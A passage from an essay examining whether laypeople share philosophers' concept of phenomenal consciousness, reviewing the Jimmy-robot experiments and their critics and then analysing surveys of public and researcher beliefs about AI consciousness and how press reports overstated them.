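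Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, suggests that some people may have no problem intuitions at all. This would be hard to explain on the accounts that Chalmers favours, which appeal to basic features of perception and introspection that presumably everyone shares. Realists who think that consciousness itself produces these intuitions have a particular difficulty, since people without them are conscious too. Irvine thinks that illusionists can explain the variation more easily by appealing to things that differ between people, such as styles of thinking, entrenched values or academic commitments. These can be very hard to change, so her suggestion is compatible with the fact that some philosophers keep their problem intuitions however many arguments they hear against them.

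She adds that people may also differ in how much weight they give their intuitions. Someone might feel that a pain must be more than cells firing, remember that neuroscientists know more about it than he does, and tick "agree" when Díaz asks whether pain is just brain activity. Someone who had never felt puzzled would give the same answer. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask people separately how the matter seems to them and what they believe about it.

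## Do these experiments show that laypeople lack the concept?

Most laypeople say that the robot Jimmy sees red but does not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery conclude that laypeople do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, and they need several premises to get there. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Seeing red and feeling pain are both phenomenally conscious states, and anyone who has the concept recognises them as such.
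2. Anyone who has the concept thinks that a simple robot has no phenomenally conscious states.
3. People who have the concept use it when they answer questions about the robot.
4. So people who have the concept will deny both that the robot sees red and that it feels pain.
5. Most laypeople deny only that it feels pain.
6. So most laypeople lack the concept.

According to Reuter, such tests assume that people who think a turtle feels pain are likely to think it can also have other phenomenal states, such as hunger or an experience of red. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but someone could think that a mole feels pain without thinking that it sees red. The answers about Jimmy the robot therefore count against laypeople having the concept only if the participants thought that Jimmy had no experiences at all, and nobody asked them whether they thought so.

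People can also have a concept without using it. A motorist who says that her car battery is dead has the concept of death but isn't applying it. Likewise, a layperson who says that Jimmy sees red may not be thinking about experience. And if people deny that Jimmy feels pain only because they have always heard that robots have no feelings, they may not have thought about what pain is like, so their denial isn't evidence that they have the concept.

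Even if we grant all the premises about people who have the concept, the figures do not show that most laypeople lack it. If the answers in 2010 roughly followed a bell curve, the published means and standard deviations imply that about 30 per cent of philosophers and 64 per cent of laypeople were on the "yes" side when asked whether Jimmy saw red. Suppose that all the philosophers had the concept, that laypeople who had it answered as the philosophers did, and that laypeople without it always said yes. If h is the share of laypeople with the concept, then

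0.30h + 1.00(1 − h) = 0.64

and h is about 0.51. If people without the concept said yes only 80 per cent of the time, h would be about 0.32. These are rough estimates, but they show how little a difference between group averages reveals about individuals. On the argument's own assumptions, anything up to about half of the laypeople could have had the concept. That would still refute the claim that every conscious person has it.

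### Would careful thought change the answers?

Brian Talbot objects that quick, automatic answers are the wrong evidence, which challenges the premise that people use the concept when they answer. A fast process that reacts to cameras and moving arms might produce the same answer about Jimmy whatever the person had noticed about her own experience, in which case her answer would be evidence about that process rather than about her concepts.

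Sytsma and Machery (2011) replied to Talbot in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions*, and *Consciousness and Cognition* published the exchange in 2012. They cited the three experiments, which used the Cognitive Reflection Test or a poor printout, in which most people said that Jimmy saw blue even when they were likely to be thinking carefully. In one of the test's problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

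Sytsma and Machery set a low threshold by counting people as reflective if they solved one problem out of three, and a test with only four possible scores is poorly suited to detecting a correlation with people's answers about Jimmy. More importantly, the test measures whether people check a tempting answer, and someone could solve all three problems without attending to what seeing is like. Sytsma later acknowledged that participants in the original study may have answered automatically, since fast and slow thinking may lead to the same answers about Jimmy. Talbot was not persuaded by either kind of evidence, the disposition to reflect or the difficulty of the text, and rejected both in the title of his 2012 paper, *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the "hard problem" of consciousness*.

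If Talbot is right, the experiments provide little evidence about whether laypeople have the concept, but his objection gives little support to the obviousness claim. The more reflection people need before the concept affects their judgements, the less plausible it is that everyone has already noticed what it refers to. Sytsma begins his chapter on the robot studies with Isaac Asimov's remark that people call things as plain as the nose on your face, though you can hardly see your own nose without a mirror. A defender could accept the comparison and say that phenomenal consciousness is obvious once someone points it out. This is close to Schwitzgebel's view, but weaker than the obviousness claim.

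### Words with several senses

The philosopher Michelle Liu, who argues that "pain" has several related senses, has made a similar point about the wider debate. *Michelle Liu and Edouard Machery*, an episode of the podcast Mind Chat in which they discuss whether philosophers invented the hard problem, introduces her as suggesting that Machery and others may be ignoring polysemy. A word is polysemous if it has several related senses, like "lunch", which can mean the food or the occasion. We switch between these senses so easily that we can say lunch was delicious but took too long. Someone who says that lunch lasted two hours is talking about the occasion, but she also knows that lunch is something you eat.

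If "see" is like "lunch", people who said that Jimmy saw red may have been using one sense of a word they also use for experience. This improves on the simplest version of the ambiguity objection because people need not have chosen between two separate meanings, and may not have noticed there was a choice.

The informational sense of "see" cannot explain all of the word's everyday uses. We say that a boxer saw stars after a punch, or that a man with a fever saw spiders on the ceiling. There were no stars or spiders to detect, so "saw" must describe how things looked to them. Polysemy alone doesn't show that any everyday sense of "see" is phenomenal, but these uses show that ordinary speakers can use the word for something close to a visual experience. They don't show whether speakers think that such an experience also occurs when someone looks at a red box, or that it belongs in the same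 category as pain. Still, they make it hard to believe that laypeople have no idea of visual experience.

### Are two mental states enough?

Wyrwa gives the most thorough criticism of the experiments, arguing that they have poor construct validity, meaning that their questions are poor measures of what they are supposed to measure. Researchers cannot observe a concept directly, so they have to decide which answers would indicate that someone has it. Wyrwa thinks they chose these indicators badly, and that the studies show how people attribute mental states but not whether they have the concept of phenomenal consciousness.

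Wyrwa complains, among other things, that the studies cover too few kinds of state. He sorted the states in sixteen papers into five categories (bodily sensations, emotions, perceptions, imagination, and others such as thoughts), and none of the papers covers more than three. He points out that seeing red and feeling pain, besides being phenomenal, are both automatic, can matter for survival, and carry information about the body or the world around it. If people treated the two alike, we could not tell which of these similarities they were responding to.

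This is a good reason to distrust a study in which laypeople seem to have the concept. It is a weaker objection to Sytsma and Machery, whose participants treated the two states differently. If having the concept meant treating all phenomenal states alike, treating two of them differently would be enough to show that someone lacked it. Wyrwa himself says that a person who calls an apple a mammal clearly lacks the concept of a mammal, and we would not need to ask her about every animal. His count also leaves out the studies of mind perception, which covered far more capacities and still found that people grouped seeing with remembering rather than with pain.

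More seriously, Wyrwa also denies that "seeing red" is an uncontroversial name for a phenomenal state. Philosophers often use the phrase because it is easy to picture, but scientists still dispute whether all perception is conscious, and the phrase leaves open whether the seeing involves any experience. Researchers who assume that laypeople understand it as philosophers do are assuming part of what they set out to test. If Wyrwa is right, saying that a robot sees red is more like denying that a platypus is a mammal than like calling an apple one. Someone who thinks that no mammal lays eggs can deny that a platypus is a mammal and still have the concept of a mammal.

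Sytsma has a partial defence, because he did not choose the examples himself. Philosophers who say that phenomenal consciousness is obvious often use the phrase "seeing red" to make the concept clear to their readers, so they can hardly complain that the phrase is unclear when he tests their claim with it. But this defence works only against those philosophers, and it does not show that people who interpret the phrase differently lack the concept.

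### A fuller test

Researchers could try to make the phrase clearer, but they might then teach people the concept they are testing for. Wyrwa illustrates the difficulty with a sentence about the melody of your favourite music making you feel joy. The sentence may draw a reader's attention to what hearing the music is like, or only to the tune and a tapping foot. He thinks nobody yet knows how to write a description that reliably draws attention to what an experience is like without using philosophers' terms.

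He therefore proposes to test many more cases. Some stories would describe beings to which experts attribute phenomenal states of every kind, including thoughts and the sense of self. Others would describe beings to which experts attribute only non-phenomenal mental states, such as an ability that someone is not using or the processing of an image shown too briefly to be experienced. Experts would read the stories first, to check that they attribute or withhold each state based on whether they consider it phenomenal. Laypeople would count as having the concept only if they attributed phenomenal states in the first set of stories and only non-phenomenal states in the second.

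It would be impressive if laypeople passed this test, because few features other than phenomenality are shared by a toothache, a daydream and the taste of coffee but absent from stored knowledge. But if people and dogs appeared in one set of stories and robots in the other, participants could pass just by asking whether something was alive. Sytsma and Machery warned about this problem in 2009, when they required evidence that people were not relying on some other difference between the beings. It would be better to use the same person in both sets. For instance, a woman could see a word on a sign in one story and, in the other, fail to notice a word that flashes on a screen but still affects her next choice.

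If laypeople failed, the result would be much harder to interpret. Someone might say the woman saw the flashed word because it affected her choice, using "see" in the informational sense. Adding more stories does not make the verbs clearer. Consulting experts beforehand does not help either, since it shows how experts understand the stories, not how laypeople do. Wyrwa even allows researchers to replace the expert check with educated guesses, although he says elsewhere that scholars should not decide on their own authority which everyday phrases match their jargon. His design therefore resolves his complaint about too few kinds of state but only partly resolves his complaint about wording.

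The pass mark may also be too strict. Even Michael Tye, an expert on qualia, might well fail, because he doubts that thoughts have any feel of their own.

### Do experts share the concept?

All these comparisons treat experts as the standard for laypeople, which makes sense only if the experts share a concept. Sytsma and Machery suspect that many psychologists and neuroscientists lack that concept, but this is still unconfirmed.

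Scientists who do use the term "phenomenal consciousness" disagree about it. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, reject Ned Block's division of consciousness into phenomenal and access types. They propose a single type with two necessary conditions. The brain must represent something in a format that could give it a distinctive quality from the first-person perspective, which they call potentially phenomenal content, and other systems in the brain must have access to that content. They hope this will help reconcile theories that locate consciousness in the brain's sensory areas with theories that require wider cognitive processing, since each could be explaining one of the conditions.

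*In defense of a distinction* (Phillips, 2026) replies that Block's view is easy to restate in terms of conditions. Block thinks that a state can meet the condition for phenomenal consciousness without meeting the one for access consciousness, or the other way round. He may be wrong, but Phillips argues that defining consciousness to require both conditions can't refute him. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". If scientists adopted it, they would still need a term for states that someone feels without access to them, if only to say that there are none.

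Mudrik and colleagues agree with Block that the concepts of phenomenal and access consciousness are different, and that access to information does not logically guarantee any experience. They therefore seem to have the concept that Sytsma and Machery were looking for. But they use the word "phenomenal" differently from Block. On their view, an unconscious state can have potentially phenomenal content, whereas Block calls a state phenomenal only if there is something it is like to be in it. A researcher who asked both camps to sort states into phenomenal and non-phenomenal would have to explain the question first, as with laypeople.

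The scientific dispute also shows that people can share a concept and still sort cases differently. According to recurrent processing theory, which says that feedback within the brain's sensory areas is enough for experience, a person can experience a red image even while firmly denying that she saw it. According to global workspace theory, she experiences it only if her brain broadcasts the information widely. Supporters of the two theories could read the same story about her and disagree about whether she experienced red. This wouldn't show that either side lacks the concept of experience, because they disagree about when experience occurs, not about what it is. Laypeople may have rough theories too, for example that a working camera is enough for visual experience but that pain requires flesh.

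Laypeople and philosophers agreed that the student saw red. They disagreed about a robot, which many philosophers would consider a hard case. Sytsma could reply that seeing red is a standard example, unlike the unusual cases scientists disagree about, but it is a standard example of what happens in people, not in robots.

### Who has to prove what?

In the abstract of their reply to Talbot, Sytsma and Machery say their evidence suggests that ordinary people do not think of experiences as having phenomenal qualities. In his chapter on the robot studies, Sytsma defends a weaker version of this conclusion, that the existence of phenomenally conscious states is not obvious from first-person experience of states like seeing red and feeling pain. The experiments support the weaker claim better, because an idea may not be obvious even to people who have it.

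The modest claim is also enough to challenge the argument that phenomenal consciousness must exist because it is obvious. *Attributions of Consciousness* (Sytsma 2014) describes this argument as common. Anyone who makes it needs some evidence that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to people in general. Wyrwa agrees that supporters of the obviousness claim should give reasons for it, but rejects the conclusion that laypeople lack the concept.

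Supporters of a shared concept who say that laypeople used it in these experiments have to accept that laypeople credited a simple box-sorting machine with visual experiences. They also have to explain why so many philosophers disagree about the machine, when phenomenal consciousness is supposedly obvious to both groups.

To show that laypeople lack the concept, sceptics need a different experiment, in which people fail even though the task clearly calls for the concept. Researchers could give laypeople Schwitzgebel's lists of positive and negative examples and ask them to sort new cases involving ordinary people, such as an itch, a remembered tune and the growth of a fingernail. The examples might teach people the concept, but that would be a problem only if they succeeded. If they failed even with this help, it would be hard to maintain that they already had the concept.

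## What have surveys about AI consciousness asked and found?

In the robot experiments, people judged imaginary machines and answered questions that used everyday verbs like "see" and "feel". Researchers who survey opinion about AI ask about systems that people can talk to, and they mostly use the terms "conscious", "sentient" and "subjective experience". They differ in which terms they use, how fully they explain them and how they score the answers, so their headline figures for roughly the same question range from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

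### The main surveys

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results of the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey began in late 2021, about seven months before Google engineer Blake Lemoine made the news by arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The researchers repeated it with new representative samples of US adults in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The paper defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, which ties it to valence. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI system was already sentient, and people attributed more of a mind to AI than in 2021.

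Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT in mid-2023. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 (certain it was not conscious) to 100 (certain it was), according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults in July and August 2024 to rate ChatGPT's capacity for phenomenal consciousness on a similar scale, from "clearly does not have conscious experiences" to "clearly has conscious experiences".

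In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Chalmers co-wrote the paper and helped design the survey. Only 6 per cent of the invited researchers took part, but they were told only that the survey was about AI, so the invitation probably did not attract people with a special interest in consciousness.

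Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, showed 123 South Korean adults passages written by Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Participants read a brief explanation of subjective consciousness, rated all the passages, and then judged how likely the AI was to be subjectively conscious.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
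|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | Representative samples of US adults | Whether some AI system is already sentient | 20% believed so |
| ChatGPT, mid-2023 | 300 US residents | Whether ChatGPT is conscious, from 1 to 100 | 67% answered above 1 |
| Subjective experience, May 2024 | 825 US adults | The chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists, after a definition | Median 5% |
| Subjective experience, May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | The same | Median 1% |
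| ChatGPT, July–August 2024 | 410 US adults | ChatGPT's capacity for phenomenal consciousness, from 1 to 100 | 57% answered above 1; median 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 123 South Korean adults | How likely AI is to have subjective consciousness, from 1 to 5, after an explanation | 91% answered above 1; 46% answered 4 or 5 |

All of these answers concern systems released by the summer of 2024, so they are not evidence of what people think about the much more capable models of late 2026.

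Dreksler and colleagues gave participants the fullest definition. They defined subjective experience as being able to experience the world "from a single point of view", gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples, and added that for an AI system to have it would mean that "there is something it is like to be that AI system". Participants could reread the definition by moving the cursor over the term. So in the main part of the survey, the researchers tried to give people the philosophers' concept rather than find out whether they already had it.

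### What counts as "some possibility"?

Colombatto and her co-authors counted any answer above 1 on a hundred-point scale as attributing some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT. In 2024, 57 per cent of participants met this standard, but the median rating was 6. The published figures imply that the people who answered above 1 gave an average rating of about 37, which is below the midpoint of the scale.

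The press reported the 2023 result differently. Live Science's headline was that most ChatGPT users think AI models have conscious experiences, and the University of Waterloo's headline followed the question *Is AI conscious?* with "Most people say yes". That "yes" would include anyone who gave ChatGPT a score of just 2 out of 100.

The same scoring would count many AI researchers as believers. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median researcher thought there was a 1 per cent chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, so at least half of the researchers gave an answer above zero. Among the public, at least half answered 5 per cent or more and at least a quarter answered zero, so between 50 and 75 per cent allowed some possibility. Colombatto and colleagues found 57 per cent a few months later, so the two surveys agree more closely than their headline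 results suggest.

The share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating rose from 33 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2024. With samples of these sizes, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred. But participants in the later study also did a task in which they could revise their quiz answers after seeing advice. The researchers told them that the advice came from ChatGPT, although it came from earlier participants' answers, and this might have affected their opinion of ChatGPT. The task is unlikely to explain the fall, because the half or so of participants who rated ChatGPT before doing it gave slightly lower ratings than the others. The later study also excluded 82 people who had failed too many attention checks in the quiz. Careless people tend to scatter their answers across a scale, so removing them could have raised the share at the bottom.

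Participants in 2024 also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 other mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned what psychologists call experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Ratings of consciousness were related more strongly to ratings of experience than to ratings of intelligence. This suggests that people asked about "conscious experiences" thought largely about feelings. However, the experience items covered only emotions and pleasures, not seeing or hearing, so the study could not show whether people connect consciousness with perception.

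### Forecasts

Dreksler and colleagues asked about half of the participants how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain years. The medians below come from 368 members of the public and 265 AI researchers. The last column comes from a separate question they asked all participants.

| | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
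| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |

Answers varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the public put the chance for 2100 at 24 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 95 per cent or more.

The other participants answered the question in reverse, by naming the year by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The median answers for 10 and 50 per cent were 2030 and 2050 in both groups. For 90 per cent, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public, whereas the half of the public who answered the first version gave a median chance of 60 per cent by 2100. The second version did not allow people to answer "never", so those who think that machines cannot have experiences could not give their real view. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. They found no significant difference between the two versions in the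 year at which people's forecasts passed 50 per cent, so the wording seems to matter most for the higher probabilities.

Forecasts were much earlier in the 2023 AIMS survey, where the median American expected sentient AI within five years. Anthis and colleagues asked about sentience. If people take this to mean awareness of one's surroundings, they may expect it sooner than subjective experience as Dreksler and colleagues defined it.

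Philosophers and other specialists have answered similar questions. Dreksler and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey in which 82 per cent of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that existing AI systems were conscious, while 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. They were more divided about whether future systems would be conscious, with 39 per cent accepting or leaning towards that view and 27 per cent rejecting or leaning against it. In 2018 and 2019, two-thirds of the people surveyed at a conference on consciousness thought that present or future machines could be conscious. In 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimates were a 20 per cent chance of "digital minds" by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. These estimates are close to the forecasts that AI researchers and the public made in 2024.

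### Perceiving without feeling

Before seeing the full definition, participants in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues read one-line descriptions of eight mental capacities. For each, they chose the earliest year in which at least one AI system would be more likely than not to have it. The options were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". The table shows how many chose 2024 and how many chose "never" for six of the capacities.

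| Capacity | Public: 2024 | Public: never | Researchers: 2024 | Researchers: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 6% | 40% | 1% |
| Perception and awareness | 25% | 18% | 41% | 2% |
| Subjective experience | 18% | 24% | 17% | 12% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 31% | 8% | 14% |
| Valenced experience | 6% | 47% | 11% | 21% |
| Emotions | 5% | 52% | 6% | 26% |

Both groups were much more willing to say that AI could perceive the world than that it could feel pleasure or pain. Sytsma and Machery found the same pattern with Jimmy, their box-sorting robot, but here the questions were about real systems, and each person judged all eight capacities. We can therefore work out the minimum number of people who credited AI with one capacity but not another. In 2024, 25 per cent of the public credited AI with perception and only 6 per cent with valenced (pleasant or unpleasant) experience,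 so at least 19 per cent credited it with the first but not the second. By the same reasoning, at least 12 per cent credited it with subjective experience but not with valenced experience.

But "perceiving" has the same double meaning as "seeing". AI researchers routinely use "perception" for what software does when it recognises a face in a photograph, which may be why they were more willing than the public to say that AI perceives. The description of subjective experience, "having experiences that feel like something from a single point of view", is harder to read as mere information processing, and the two groups gave nearly the same answer for 2024.

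Answers to a question put only to AI researchers give more evidence that valence makes people sceptical. The researchers estimated the probability of "suffering sentient AI systems", able to experience pain. Their median estimates were 0 per cent for 2024 and 40 per cent for 2100, compared with 1 and 70 per cent for subjective experience, although that definition also mentioned pain. It is reasonable to give suffering a lower probability, because it is only one kind of subjective experience. The size of the gap in 2100 shows how much a survey's result can depend on which experiences its questions mention.

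### What do people think "consciousness" requires?

Dreksler and colleagues began their survey with the question that bears most directly on the concept of phenomenal consciousness. They randomly assigned each participant one of three words, "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency", and asked which of the same eight capacities it requires. Participants could choose as many as they liked. If people use "consciousness" as philosophers of mind do, nearly all who were assigned that word should have chosen subjective experience. The table shows the percentage who chose each capacity. Each word was judged by 266 to 271 members of the public and 191 to 197 researchers.

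| Capacity | Public: consciousness | Public: sentience | Public: agency | Researchers: consciousness | Researchers: sentience | Researchers: agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 88 | 83 | 71 | 79 | 69 | 54 |
| Perception and awareness | 87 | 77 | 74 | 65 | 73 | 76 |
| Emotions | 61 | 68 | 43 | 36 | 47 | 23 |
| Motivation and action | 59 | 54 | 69 | 50 | 54 | 71 |
| Free will | 59 | 65 | 72 | 49 | 46 | 50 |
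| Intelligence | 53 | 53 | 66 | 52 | 46 | 66 |
| Valenced experience | 53 | 59 | 43 | 32 | 40 | 25 |
| Subjective experience | 51 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 55 | 27 |

Only about half of the public said that consciousness requires subjective experience. The public chose it less often than any other capacity, for both consciousness and sentience. They chose self-awareness and perception far more often, which fits Sytsma and Snater's evidence that people mostly use "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control.

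Philosophers normally think a being could have agency, the capacity to act on its own goals, without having any experience. The researchers' answers partly reflect this, since twice as many chose subjective experience for consciousness as for agency. Among the public, the figures for the three words were 51, 49 and 45 per cent, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The public did distinguish the three words on every other capacity, so they were not answering at random. For example, they chose emotions more often for consciousness and sentience, and free will more often for agency. But the description of subjective experience did not seem to capture what they thought was special about consciousness.

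This is some of the best evidence that laypeople do not use the word "consciousness" for phenomenal consciousness, but weaker evidence about whether they have the concept. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the short description may have been too unintuitive for people to see the connection, or that people did not think about it long enough. When people fill in a checklist, they also leave out statements they presumably believe, as they did with Sytsma's lists about Jimmy. Someone who had already ticked "emotions" and "perception and awareness" may have thought that these covered subjective experience. The word "subjective" may also have confused people, since in everyday English it often means "a matter of opinion".

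Most AI researchers also count as laypeople here, since few are likely to have studied much philosophy. Those surveyed were less likely than the public to say that consciousness requires emotions or valenced experience, but no more likely to say that it requires subjective experience. Technical knowledge of AI evidently does not bring people's use of the word "consciousness" much closer to that of philosophers.

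### What makes a chatbot seem conscious?

Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI system could do as well as a skilled person only if it had subjective experience. Among those with an opinion, 73 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of researchers said it would need subjective experience to be a therapist. A third of the public and a fifth of researchers thought it would need subjective experience even to chat online without the other person realising it was an AI. People who believe this have a reason to think a convincing chatbot is conscious, whatever they mean by "conscious".

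Kang and colleagues investigated which features of a chatbot's writing have this effect. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, and three of the researchers scored every passage on eight features, such as logical reasoning, fluency and empathy. The participants, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated from 1 to 5 how conscious each one seemed. Kang and colleagues then fitted a separate equation for each participant:

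rating = b₀ + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × emotionality + … + b₈ × knowledge

Each of b₁ to b₈ measures how much the participant's rating rose or fell when a passage scored one point higher on the corresponding feature and the same on the others. Unlike most of the robot experiments, this design shows how an individual sorts cases, not just how groups differ on average.

Passages tended to be rated higher when the AI reflected on its own states or expressed emotions, and lower when it displayed a lot of knowledge. But people varied widely. The eight features together predicted the ratings of only 82 of the 123 participants to a statistically significant degree. Self-reflection and knowledge each made a significant difference for 39 people, and emotionality for 35, so no feature clearly mattered to a majority. Kang and colleagues divided the 82 participants into seven groups and found that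 fluent writing lowered ratings in one and raised them in another.

The preference for self-reflection suggests that people were looking for self-awareness, which fits their answers about what consciousness requires. However, participants had just read an explanation of subjective consciousness, so the study cannot show which features they would have looked for without it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* adds that the cues that influence people's judgements need not correspond to the properties that would make a system conscious. For example, a chatbot trained on human writing can write movingly about an inner life whether or not it has one.

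At the end of the study, 57 of the 123 participants rated the likelihood that AI has subjective consciousness at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is far more belief than any of the American surveys found, but it is risky to attribute the difference to culture. The participants had just read 99 passages that the researchers had chosen for a study of apparent consciousness. In addition, 70 per cent of them were in their twenties or thirties, and 93 per cent had a degree. The paper also describes the question in one place as whether Claude 3 Opus has subjective consciousness and in another as whether AI could have it, and many people would answer no to the first and yes to the second.

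Participants who used chatbots more often thought AI consciousness was more likely (a correlation of 0.31). Live Science reports that more frequent users in the 2023 American survey also gave higher ratings. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, but people who find chatbots lifelike may also enjoy talking to them more. Neither survey followed people over time, so we can't separate the two explanations using their results.

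Kang and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.34, between AI consciousness ratings and how much people said they knew about language models. But the AI researchers surveyed in May 2024 knew far more about these models than most people, and their median estimate of the chance that any AI system had subjective experience was lower than the public's. The correlation therefore doesn't show that expertise leads people to believe AI is conscious.

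## What can answers to those surveys tell us?

A person's answer to a question about AI consciousness depends on what she believes about AI and what she takes "conscious" to mean. Most laypeople probably don't use the word to mean phenomenal consciousness, so pollsters cannot assume that their answers are about it.

Dictionary.com lists eight senses of "conscious", according to Sytsma and Snater, including being aware of what one is doing, being deliberate, and being "known to oneself; felt". An accountant who uses a chatbot every day might think it is aware of what it is doing, because it finds mistakes in her spreadsheets and corrects its own when she points them out. She might also think it feels nothing. If a pollster asks her whether the chatbot is conscious, she can truthfully answer yes in one sense and no in another. If the poll allows only one answer, she and a colleague with the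 same beliefs about the chatbot may answer differently.

How respondents interpret "conscious" could make a large difference to the results. In the May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 per cent of the public thought that some AI system was probably already intelligent, but only 5 per cent thought that one probably had emotions. A question about whether any AI system is conscious could produce either figure from the same public, depending on whether everyone took "conscious" to mean "intelligent" or "having emotions".

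People don't always notice that the word "consciousness" is ambiguous. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* describes interviews with a couple of dozen people, who meant quite different things by the word and were often surprised to learn that others didn't share their meaning. The interviews were few and informal, but they suggest that survey participants won't usually consider which sense the pollster means.

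### How "some possibility" became "yes"

The meaning of a survey result can change when researchers restate it. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) discuss a 2023 survey of 300 US residents about ChatGPT. They first report, cautiously, that most participants attributed "some possibility" of phenomenal consciousness to such systems, but in their conclusion they write that two-thirds thought ChatGPT had "varying degrees" of it. A participant could think there is some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious without thinking that it is conscious to some degree.

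The scale measured certainty, so a low number should mean a low probability that ChatGPT is conscious. But Colombatto told Imprint, the University of Waterloo's student newspaper, that the two-thirds ranged from people who attributed "a little bit of consciousness" to people who thought ChatGPT was as conscious as a human. Some participants may well have also taken the scale to measure how conscious ChatGPT is.

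The table compares the survey with the university's headline, "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes", and with the news reports.

| | In the survey | In the headlines and news reports |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Any number above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100 | "Yes" |
| Who gave it | 300 US residents | "Most people", or "most ChatGPT users" |
| The system | ChatGPT in mid-2023 | "AI" |
| The property | Phenomenal consciousness | Having "feelings and memories", or conscious experiences "just like humans" |

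The comparison with humans comes from Live Science, and the mention of memories comes from the University of Waterloo. Most of these changes strengthen the claim, but adding memories changes the subject, since Colombatto and colleagues' later study classed memory with intelligence, not with experience. Academics have repeated the stronger version too. Peters (2026) cites the survey in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* as finding that most participants claimed that ChatGPT was conscious.

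The 2024 figures allow a rough check on whether most people leaned towards yes. In that study, the 57 per cent of participants who answered above 1 gave an average answer of about 37. Let f be the share of this group who answered 51 or more. It is largest if they all chose exactly 51 and everyone else in the group chose 2:

51f + 2(1 − f) = 37

This gives f ≈ 0.71, so at most about 41 per cent of participants (71 per cent of 57 per cent) were on the "yes" side of the scale, and the real figure was probably lower.

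Most people would also want much more than "some possibility" before acting on it. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the public's median answer was 67 per cent. Someone who gave ChatGPT 10 out of 100 was presumably far less confident than that.

Live Science also reports that the researchers said non-experts do not understand phenomenal consciousness the way a neuroscientist or psychologist would. If so, some of the two-thirds may not have been expressing any opinion about phenomenal consciousness.

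### Does a definition solve the problem?

If researchers supply a definition, as Dreksler and colleagues did, everyone at least reads the same words. But some people may learn the concept from that definition, and their answers would then show what the public thinks after an explanation, not what it thought before.

Both kinds of opinion are useful. A legislature considering protections for AI systems has reason to want the informed view. A company that wants to predict how customers will treat its chatbot needs the view people already hold, because its customers won't have read a definition first.

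A definition can also influence the answer. One that mentioned only sights and sounds, not pleasure and pain, might well have produced higher estimates. Even with a definition available, the people surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues weren't very sure of their forecasts, and the public's median confidence was 52 out of 100.

To measure the effect of a definition, researchers could give it to a random half of the participants. They could also check whether people had understood it by asking them to sort new examples. If researchers excluded everyone who failed, the remaining participants might no longer represent the public. More than half of the eligible participants in Fischer and Sytsma's zombie experiment failed its checks. It would be better to publish the results both with and without the people who failed.

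### The robot and the 5 per cent

Laypeople tended to say that Jimmy, the box-sorting robot, saw red. Yet the US public's median estimate of the chance that any AI system had subjective experience was 5 per cent, under a definition that explicitly included visual experience. Robots that sort objects by colour already exist. If seeing red is a visual experience, anyone who thinks such a robot sees red should be at least as confident that some AI system has subjective experience.

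Some people probably hold both of the conflicting views. At least three-quarters of the public put the chance that any existing AI system had subjective experience at 25 per cent or less. The answers in 2010 suggest that about 64 per cent of laypeople were on the "yes" side about Jimmy seeing red. If both figures held in one population, at least 39 per cent of people (64 + 75 − 100) would hold both views.

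Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so any explanation is an inference from separate studies. The simplest explanation is that people understood "saw red" in the informational sense and the definition in the phenomenal sense. If so, laypeople can at least learn the concept from a definition. However, people also tended to say that the robot "experienced red", so the word "experience" cannot have been enough to produce the phenomenal reading. The difference would have to come from the rest of the definition.

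An explanation closer to Sytsma's view is that people never grasped the concept. The definition mentioned pleasure, pain and an internal perspective, and readers may have thought that a system needed all of them. If so, they could think that Jimmy sees red but has no subjective experience, and the 5 per cent would be weak evidence about whether people think that AI systems have visual experiences.

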